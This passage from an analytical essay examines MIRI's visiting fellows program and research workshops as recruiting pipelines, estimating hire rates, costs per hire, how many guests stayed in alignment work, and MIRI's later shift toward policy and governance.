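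MIRI openly used workshops to hire. It ended the March 2014 announcement by telling anyone who wanted to join the team to apply for a future research workshop. But the May 2014 workshop was only for people who had attended before, and MIRI didn't hold another for newcomers until May 2015. In the meantime, newcomers could join MIRIx, a program of workshops that local groups organised, which about 85 people had attended by the time of the 2014 review.

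### Conversion rates

The next table counts people who took research jobs, excluding anyone already on staff. The two-year period runs from each person's first workshop. The 2015 row covers the six introductory workshops, which had 40 different guests from outside MIRI. Five of them had attended the original series, leaving 35 newcomers.

| Program | Participants | Hired within two years | Hired by the end of 2017 |
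|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting fellows, 2009–11 | At least 17 | None documented | None documented |
| Research workshops, 2012–14 | 34 | 3 (9 per cent) | At least 6 (18 per cent) |
| Introductory workshops, 2015 | 35 | 1 (3 per cent) | At least 2 (6 per cent) |

Of the workshop participants, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire joined within two years, though LaVictoire met that limit by only a few weeks. Taylor, Critch and Demski joined later. The figures for 2017 are minimums because they depend partly on workshop lists, which name only the staff who attended.

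The 17 visiting fellows counted here are the 15 from summer 2009 plus Kaj Sotala and Thomas Colthurst, who came in 2010, but there were certainly more. If de Blanc and Rayhawk were both fellows before they were researchers, at most 2 of the 17 fellows, or 12 per cent, became researchers, and a full count of the fellows would lower that rate. Adding Murray, who managed the program, wouldn't change the number of researchers. Even on these generous assumptions, the fellows program turned a smaller share of its participants into researchers than the workshops eventually did.

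The workshops had some advantages over the fellows program that had little to do with their format. MIRI chose workshop guests for their mathematical ability, which the institute had not required of its fellows. MIRI was also expanding its research team in 2014 and 2015, so a good guest had a better chance of a job than an equally good fellow in 2010.

### The cost of a hire

If the fellows program cost $15,000 a month throughout, as it did in early 2011, it cost about $330,000 from June 2009 to the end of March 2011. It produced no documented research hire, so we can't calculate a cost per hire. If de Blanc and Rayhawk both count as hires, the cost was about $165,000 each, or four and a half years of Salamon's 2011 salary.

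If donations covered almost all of the program's costs, as the staff said, the institute spent very little money to find its managers and any researchers, though the program also took Salamon's and Murray's time.

MIRI's workshop records don't include costs, but the guests' time can partly stand in for them. Excluding Yudkowsky, guests spent about 507 days at the seven workshops if everyone stayed as planned, or roughly 85 days for each of the six hires. A cost of $165,000 per hire would mean that MIRI spent $990,000 on the workshops, or nearly $2,000 per guest per day. Flights and rooms for a week in Berkeley are unlikely to have cost that much. The calculation leaves out the time Yudkowsky and Herreshoff spent preparing the Löbian obstacle.

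### The introductory workshops of 2015

By 2015, MIRI needed researchers more than money. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a question-and-answer session held a week into his job as director, Soares said MIRI was "talent-constrained" but well placed to solve the problem within six months. He mentioned Taylor's arrival, one or two other researchers who were close to joining, the summer's remaining workshops and a summer fellows program. He thought MIRI could plausibly hire a handful of researchers that year, and would then probably be short of money again. Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant all joined in that period, so his forecast was about right. MIRI later reported that its research team had doubled in 2015, and that it slowed its growth in 2016 to let the new people settle in.

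The introductory workshops each covered one part of the technical agenda and seem to have been less demanding than the original series. Someone attending that June commented under Soares's answers that not really knowing formal logic wasn't "proving too much of a barrier".

Garrabrant came to the first of these workshops in May 2015 and joined MIRI in December. Sam Eisenstat, then at Twitter, came to the same workshop. He was at Google in March 2017 and at MIRI by November, so he probably joined just after the two-year limit.

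MIRI hired two of the 40 guests who came for three days each. That is 60 guest-days per hire, fewer than in the original series. Two hires are too few to show that the shorter format was more efficient, but they suggest that MIRI could meet many more people briefly and wait to see who kept working on the problems.

A conversion rate also gives every hire equal weight. In June 2015 Soares named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Just over a year later he credited Garrabrant's logical induction with serious progress on two, "maybe three". Even if MIRI had hired nobody else from the introductory workshops, Soares would have had good reason to be pleased with the workshops.

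MIRI also revived the residential program on a smaller scale, holding the MIRI Summer Fellows Program with CFAR from 7 to 26 July 2015. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a description of the program as "relatively successful" at recruiting staff but doesn't name the recruits. The program may therefore have contributed to some of the 2015 hires.

### People who stayed outside

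Mihály Bárász, one of the original four at the November 2012 workshop, had agreed to join MIRI by October 2016, at the same time as Demski. He doesn't appear in MIRI's later participant lists, and it isn't clear whether he started. If he did, the conversion rate for the workshops was at least 7 in 34, or 21 per cent.

Christiano's absence from the staff is more surprising, since he attended five of the seven workshops. He was a research associate, one of the outside researchers who collaborated with MIRI, but its workshop lists never include him as staff. There is no record of a job offer to him. In October 2016 Soares wrote that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a good theory of how it reasons, and that this was a central reason they prioritized different projects. The disagreement may also be why Christiano didn't join.

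Of the seven guests who attended at least three workshops, only Fallenstein and LaVictoire had joined MIRI by the end of 2015. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky for years but was still at Google in December 2016, so a person could do a good deal of research with MIRI and keep another job.

MIRI offered to pay a philosopher to write up its decision theory, and she declined. This is the clearest case of someone turning MIRI down, though the offer was for a single project rather than a job.

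### Did the workshops find people or test them?

At least nine guests had written on LessWrong before their first workshop. MIRI hired Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Demski from this group, or 44 per cent of the nine. It hired only Taylor and Critch from the other 25, or 8 per cent. Critch probably knew MIRI already, so Taylor is the only one of the six who may have been new to its circle. The guests most likely to have had no earlier ties, such as the philosophers from Munich and the mathematicians from Harvard, did not join its staff.

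These numbers are strong evidence that the workshops were better for testing people than for finding them. They are weaker evidence of who was good at the research, because the share of participants MIRI hired also depended on who wanted to work there. A tenure-track mathematician who did brilliant work for a week might not have considered leaving for a small nonprofit, while a regular on LessWrong might have been hoping for an offer.

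The test still mattered, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues offered Soares a job only after working with him, although they could have read his posts without inviting him anywhere. It also let Soares see what the work was like before he left Google.

Taylor explained that by 2016 MIRI was looking for people who could turn part of a confusing philosophical question into mathematics. Soares also wanted researchers to have their own view of what solving the whole alignment problem would require. Malo Bourgon, by then chief operating officer, said MIRI was prioritizing people who could "write well and quickly". MIRI planned to expand the research team to between 13 and 17 people, and had created a junior post, the assistant research fellowship, with a fixed term of one or two years. MIRI had to pay these fellows a salary, but it could assess them for much longer than at a week-long workshop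 in Berkeley.

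## How many participants stayed in alignment

At least nine of the 34 guests at MIRI's research workshops went on to work mainly on alignment or on the wider risks of AI. At least three did so for five years or more, and at least two were still doing so in 2026. The last figure is probably much too low, because only MIRI's workshop lists cover every guest, and nobody from the original series appears in them after 2017.

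### What counts as staying

The count uses three tests:

- At any time: the guest worked mainly on AI alignment or AI risk at some point after his or her first workshop.
- Five years: the guest did such work for at least five years in total.
- 2026: the guest does such work in 2026.

Work on AI risk includes policy and public warnings as well as technical research. People who work mainly on something else, such as a Google engineer who gives MIRI an occasional weekend, don't count, even if they return for another workshop.

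MIRI recorded where each guest worked or studied at the time of each workshop. The table gives the last of these affiliations, or a later role where another source mentions one. Most of the affiliations are about ten years old, and many people will have moved since. A question mark means that the evidence doesn't show whether the person meets the test. Someone who joined an AI company's safety team and never came back to MIRI would get a question mark, so the mark doesn't imply that a person left the field.

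| Person | Tie before first workshop | Last affiliation listed, or later role | At any time | Five years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | Worked on AI risk | Oxford, 2013 | Yes | ? | ? |
| Daniel Dewey | Worked on AI risk | Oxford, 2013 | Yes | ? | ? |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Worked on AI risk | Google, 2016 | ? | ? | ? |
| Paul Christiano | LessWrong | Head of the Alignment Research Center, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
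| Wei Dai | LessWrong | Independent, 2017 | ? | ? | ? |
| Abram Demski | LessWrong | Left MIRI in 2024, published on alignment in 2025 | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Benya Fallenstein | LessWrong | MIRI, 2016 | Yes | ? | ? |
| Patrick LaVictoire | LessWrong | MIRI, 2017 | Yes | ? | ? |
| Vladimir Slepnev | LessWrong | Google, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Nate Soares | LessWrong | President of MIRI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
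| Jacob Steinhardt | LessWrong | Stanford, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Qiaochu Yuan | LessWrong | UC Berkeley, 2014 | ? | ? | ? |
| Nate Ackerman | None known | Harvard, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| John Baez | None known | UC Riverside, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Mihály Bárász | None known | Google, 2014 | ? | ? | ? |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | None known | LMU Munich, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Andrew Critch | None known | UC Berkeley, 2017 | Yes | ? | ? |
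| Gary Drescher | None known | Independent, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Kenny Easwaran | None known | University of Southern California, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Cameron Freer | None known | Gamalon and Borelian, 2016 | ? | ? | ? |
| Jeremy Hahn | None known | Harvard, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Jacob Hilton | None known | University of Leeds, 2015 | ? | ? | ? |
| Ramana Kumar | None known | Cambridge, 2016 | ? | ? | ? |
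| Jonathan Lee | None known | Cambridge, 2015 | ? | ? | ? |
| Jan Leike | None known | Australian National University, 2015 | ? | ? | ? |
| Wojtek Moczydlowski | None known | Google, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Michele Reilly | None known | Turing Inc., 2015 | ? | ? | ? |
| Will Sawin | None known | Princeton, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Ilya Shpitser | None known | University of Southampton, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
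| Bas Steunebrink | None known | IDSIA, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |
| Nisan Stiennon | None known | Google, 2016 | ? | ? | ? |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | None known | Stanford, 2017 | ? | ? | ? |
| Jessica Taylor | None known | Independent, 2017 | Yes | ? | ? |
| Gregory Wheeler | None known | LMU Munich, 2013 | ? | ? | ? |

The nine who pass the first test are Christiano, the six people MIRI hired, Armstrong and Dewey. Armstrong and Dewey only just pass. They were working on AI risk in Oxford before their first workshop and were still in Oxford when they returned for another one seven months later.

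Soares passes the five-year test because he has been at MIRI since 2014. Demski was on its staff by November 2017 and stayed until mid-2024. Christiano was at OpenAI by 2017, and his known later jobs were also in AI safety.

### How far the rate depends on the definition

The next table groups the guests by their earlier ties. All figures for the three tests are minimums. The last column counts guests who came to another MIRI workshop between 2015 and 2017, but it covers only workshops whose attendees' names were published.

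| Earlier tie | Guests | At any time | Five years | 2026 | Came back, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on AI risk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Had written on LessWrong | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| None known | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All guests | 34 | 9 (26 per cent) | 3 (9 per cent) | 2 (6 per cent) | 17 (50 per cent) |

Strictly, the upper limit for every test is 34, because even a philosopher whom MIRI last listed in Munich in 2013 could have changed subject since. The share working in the field in 2026 would then be between 6 and 100 per cent, a range too wide to be useful.

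A more believable upper limit is 21. It includes the 17 guests who came back, plus Armstrong, Dewey, Bárász (who agreed in 2016 to join MIRI) and Steinhardt (who was still discussing how to interest other researchers in the subject in 2014). It assumes that the other 13, most of them mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, continued their existing careers. On that assumption, between 26 and 62 per cent of the guests worked mainly on alignment or AI risk at some time, and between 6 and 62 per cent do so in 2026. The 2026 work of 19 of the 21 is unconfirmed, and checking their current jobs would narrow the second range a great deal.

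The workshops can't have recruited the three guests who already worked on AI risk. Of the remaining 31, at least 7 (23 per cent) pass the first test, 3 (10 per cent) pass the second and 2 (6 per cent) pass the third. Excluding such a small group hardly changes the rates.

The figures change much more if the nine LessWrong writers are also left out. Only Taylor and Critch then pass the first test, 2 of 22 or 9 per cent, and nobody is known to pass the others. Leaving out all nine is too strict in one way, because writing on LessWrong is not a commitment to work on AI. Soares, for example, posted there while working as an engineer at Google. But a week in Berkeley probably did not introduce any of the nine to the problem.

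The count also depends on what qualifies as alignment work. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) counted Soares as part of its communications team. If only technical research qualifies, Christiano is the only guest confirmed in 2026, or 3 per cent. If the research must also continue the workshops' own problems, Demski is the best candidate, but his work in 2026 is unconfirmed.

The workshops look more successful when judged by how many people came back. Ten of the 22 guests with no known tie attended again in 2015 or later, including eight whom MIRI never hired. Returning for an introductory workshop took only three days, but those eight had no job at MIRI to bring them back and were still interested enough to attend two or three years after their first visit.

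In November 2017, ten people met in Berkeley for a weekend to work out how MIRI's research and Christiano's might fit together. Six of them had first attended a MIRI workshop in 2012 or 2013: Christiano, Critch, Dai, Demski, Stuhlmüller and Taylor. Only Demski was on MIRI's staff at the time.

### Where the guests went

Christiano stayed in alignment but moved away from logic, the field of the reflection principle he brought to the first workshop. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview that November, he led alignment at OpenAI and then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and has recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel also credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

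In the interview, Christiano, speaking for himself, gave a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nothing slowed development. He wanted AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and he hoped AIs would find the solution themselves.

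MIRI hired Soares in 2014 to write mathematics, and he stayed, but his job changed. He was executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the world must stop anyone from building a superintelligence. In autumn 2026 he was still endorsing policy statements on MIRI's behalf.

Soares and Christiano both count as successes in a retention rate. They disagreed about alignment in 2016, and although both now want AI development to slow down, Christiano sits on the board of a leading AI company, while Soares thinks such companies are putting everyone's life at risk.

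Demski worked on the workshops' subject for longer than anyone else on record. He lost his job when MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In his LessWrong post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), he wrote that the discussions leading to the closure, and later his applications for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had no funding yet but had decided to mostly stop worrying about it and return to the most important questions. The following year he published *Understanding Trust* with two colleagues.

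His experience shows a weakness of the five-year test. Demski passes it because MIRI paid him for long enough. Taylor had left MIRI by November 2017, and MIRI described her as independent, which could mean she was doing alignment research without an employer or doing something else. Critch had returned to the University of California, Berkeley. Neither move is strong evidence about whether they were still interested in alignment, but both make it harder to count the years.

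Some participants kept doing related research while working elsewhere. Hilton had moved from Oxford to Leeds by 2015, and Leike had moved from Freiburg to Canberra by the time he attended a decision theory workshop in June 2015. Kumar was still at Cambridge in April 2016, when he returned for a workshop on software that reasons about itself. All three were building academic careers, and it isn't clear from this how much time they spent on alignment.

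Others were working in industry when they returned. By August 2016, Freer had left MIT for two companies, Gamalon and Borelian, and came to two of MIRI's machine learning workshops that year. Stiennon had gone from Stanford to Google. Herreshoff, also at Google, came to three workshops between October and December 2016.

Most of the mathematicians and philosophers whom MIRI lists only for 2013 workshops appear just once or twice. They include Sawin, who was at Princeton, Baez, at the University of California, Riverside, and Easwaran, at the University of Southern California. In a mid-year update, ALTER (2026), an Israeli group that works partly on AI safety, described possible research using category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to formalise how AI agents act and interact. The update linked to a related post by Baez, but one post doesn't make him an alignment researcher, so he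 is still marked with a question mark.

### Why the fellows have no rate

The same tests can't be used to calculate the share of visiting fellows who stayed in alignment, because nobody has published a full list of them. The best-documented group is the fifteen people from summer 2009, and at most eight of their names are known. Even if someone traced all eight careers, the share who stayed could still vary by 47 percentage points, depending on what the other seven did.

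The participants whose names are known aren't a fair sample either. They wrote about their stay, appeared in someone else's account or put their name on a paper, and such people were more likely to keep up with the institute. Among them, Blume and the two-week visitor of 2010 planned to earn money and donate some of it, while Helm was still helping MIRI in 2013. These records don't show what they do in 2026.

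Blume and the visitor also show that the tests would miss part of the program's purpose, because a former fellow who works in software for fifteen years and funds other people's research would fail all three.

### MIRI's turn away from mathematics

MIRI was mainly a mathematical research institute for about ten years, from 2013. In 2025 it wrote that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research, but this is hard to reconcile with the fellows program or with Muehlhauser's 2013 account.

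MIRI (2024) explained that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. Lack of money was not the reason. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records grants from Open Philanthropy of $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI's yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

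In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its research private by default. The last workshop on its list took place that July, for research interns from MIRI and a center at Berkeley. The decision and the end of the workshops may be connected, since outsiders can't help much with research they aren't allowed to see.

Malo Bourgon, who had helped to organise the original workshops, became chief executive in 2023. In his 2024 strategy update for MIRI, he wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI therefore adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, communication with a broad audience, and research. It expected to prioritise the first two over research.

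A footnote to the update added that Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. In 2009 Yudkowsky had been looking for olympiad medallists and young geniuses, but he now thought the problem was too hard for people as they are.

One reader welcomed the new strategy but wondered whether a staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do policy and outreach. Soares's example suggests that at least one of them could. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical research. MIRI has since reported that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but it admits that it is too early to tell whether this will change any policy.

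The agent foundations team, which included Demski and Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently and raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In the comments on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), a surprised reader argued that the point of a halt is to use the extra time for something, so MIRI ought to want the research to continue. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope for agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

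The reader's objection is strong on MIRI's own terms. If a halt lasted for decades, somebody would eventually need a theory of how machines reason, and experienced researchers are hard to replace. The employee's answer makes sense only if MIRI expected agent foundations to contribute very little even with the extra time, or thought others would fund the work.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that it would be healthier in an organisation that believed in its work. Other funders paid for little of that work at first. The AFFINE network applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and most seemed likely to apply for grants individually. After years on MIRI's staff, they had to find their own funding, much as a promising outsider would have in 2009.

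MIRI is richer than ever. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly fourteen times its annual spending around 2011. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a December fundraiser and its matching grant, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these donations roughly tripled its reserves.

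Little of this money pays for mathematics. MIRI's median budget for 2026 set aside about $2.3 million for research, but most of that went to its governance team, which studies questions such as how to monitor the computers used to train AI. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research. In June, *Announcing* (2026) described MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt, and introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. By autumn MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one on China's statements about AI governance.

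### Did the workshops make anyone stay?

Even a complete count would not show how many people work on alignment because of the workshops. MIRI invited people who already seemed interested, and there is no comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

Of the 12 guests who had already worked on AI risk or written on LessWrong, seven (58 per cent) pass the first test, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The gap partly reflects whom MIRI wanted to hire, and six of the nine confirmed cases are its own employees. But it is also what we would expect if the workshops mostly attracted people already heading for the field.

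Guests who attended more often were more likely to stay in alignment. Of the seven who came to at least three of the original workshops, three pass the first test (43 per cent), compared with six of the other 27 (22 per cent). But MIRI chose whom to invite back, and keen people were more likely to accept, so the same pattern would appear even if the workshops had no effect on anyone's commitment.

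Christiano, Fallenstein and LaVictoire had all started on their problems before their first workshop and might have continued without an invitation. Soares was also already moving toward alignment work, but the workshop probably at least hastened his move from Google to MIRI. Taylor is the most plausible outside recruit, though the evidence is mainly that nobody has documented an earlier tie.

A workshop could also make someone less likely to enter the field, for example if a mathematician spent a week on the Löbian obstacle and decided that it had nothing to do with real AI. Half the guests never came to another listed workshop after 2014, and some of them may have been put off rather than too busy.

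MIRI may once have had the data to compare workshop participants fairly with similar people who didn't attend. For the July 2013 workshop, it asked people to apply even if they couldn't make the dates. Suppose it kept a list of applicants it would gladly have invited, and some of them missed every workshop because of an exam or a wedding. They would have been about as able and interested as the participants. If 30 per cent of the participants and 20 per cent of the others later worked on alignment (invented figures), the workshops' effect would be roughly 10 percentage points. With so few people, though, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

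### Current training programs

People who want to enter the field in 2026 can choose from several organised programs. One of the larger ones, MATS, planned to match 120 fellows with experienced mentors for twelve weeks in summer 2026, with a six-month extension for some. If all 120 stay the full twelve weeks, they will spend more than fifteen times as many days there in total as all the guests spent at MIRI's seven workshops.

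MIRI now runs its own fellowship, but in governance. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) described an eight-week program for early 2026 that would pay $1,200 a week for full-time work. Fellows would spend the first week together in Berkeley and then work mostly remotely. The visiting fellows of 2009 got room, board and airfare. Even Salamon, who ran that program, earned about $690 a week in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. The new program can therefore choose from people with rent to pay who could not have afforded to join the old one.

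An alumni rate from a program like these can't be compared directly with the 6 per cent of workshop guests confirmed in 2026. Recent alumni have had a year or two to leave the field, compared with about thirteen years for the workshop guests. A program that keeps in touch with its alumni can ask them what they do, while the figure for the guests leaves out everyone whose present job is unconfirmed. An alumni rate may also count policy, security or general research at an AI company as "AI safety", which would raise it.

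The number of jobs has changed even more. A guest who wanted to work on alignment in 2013 could apply to MIRI, which had one full-time technical researcher, or to a handful of places like the Future of Humanity Institute. Christiano has since worked on an alignment team at a company and at a government institute for AI safety, neither of which existed when he came to Berkeley in November 2012. If a current program keeps a larger share of its alumni in the field, much of the difference may be due to the greater number of jobs.
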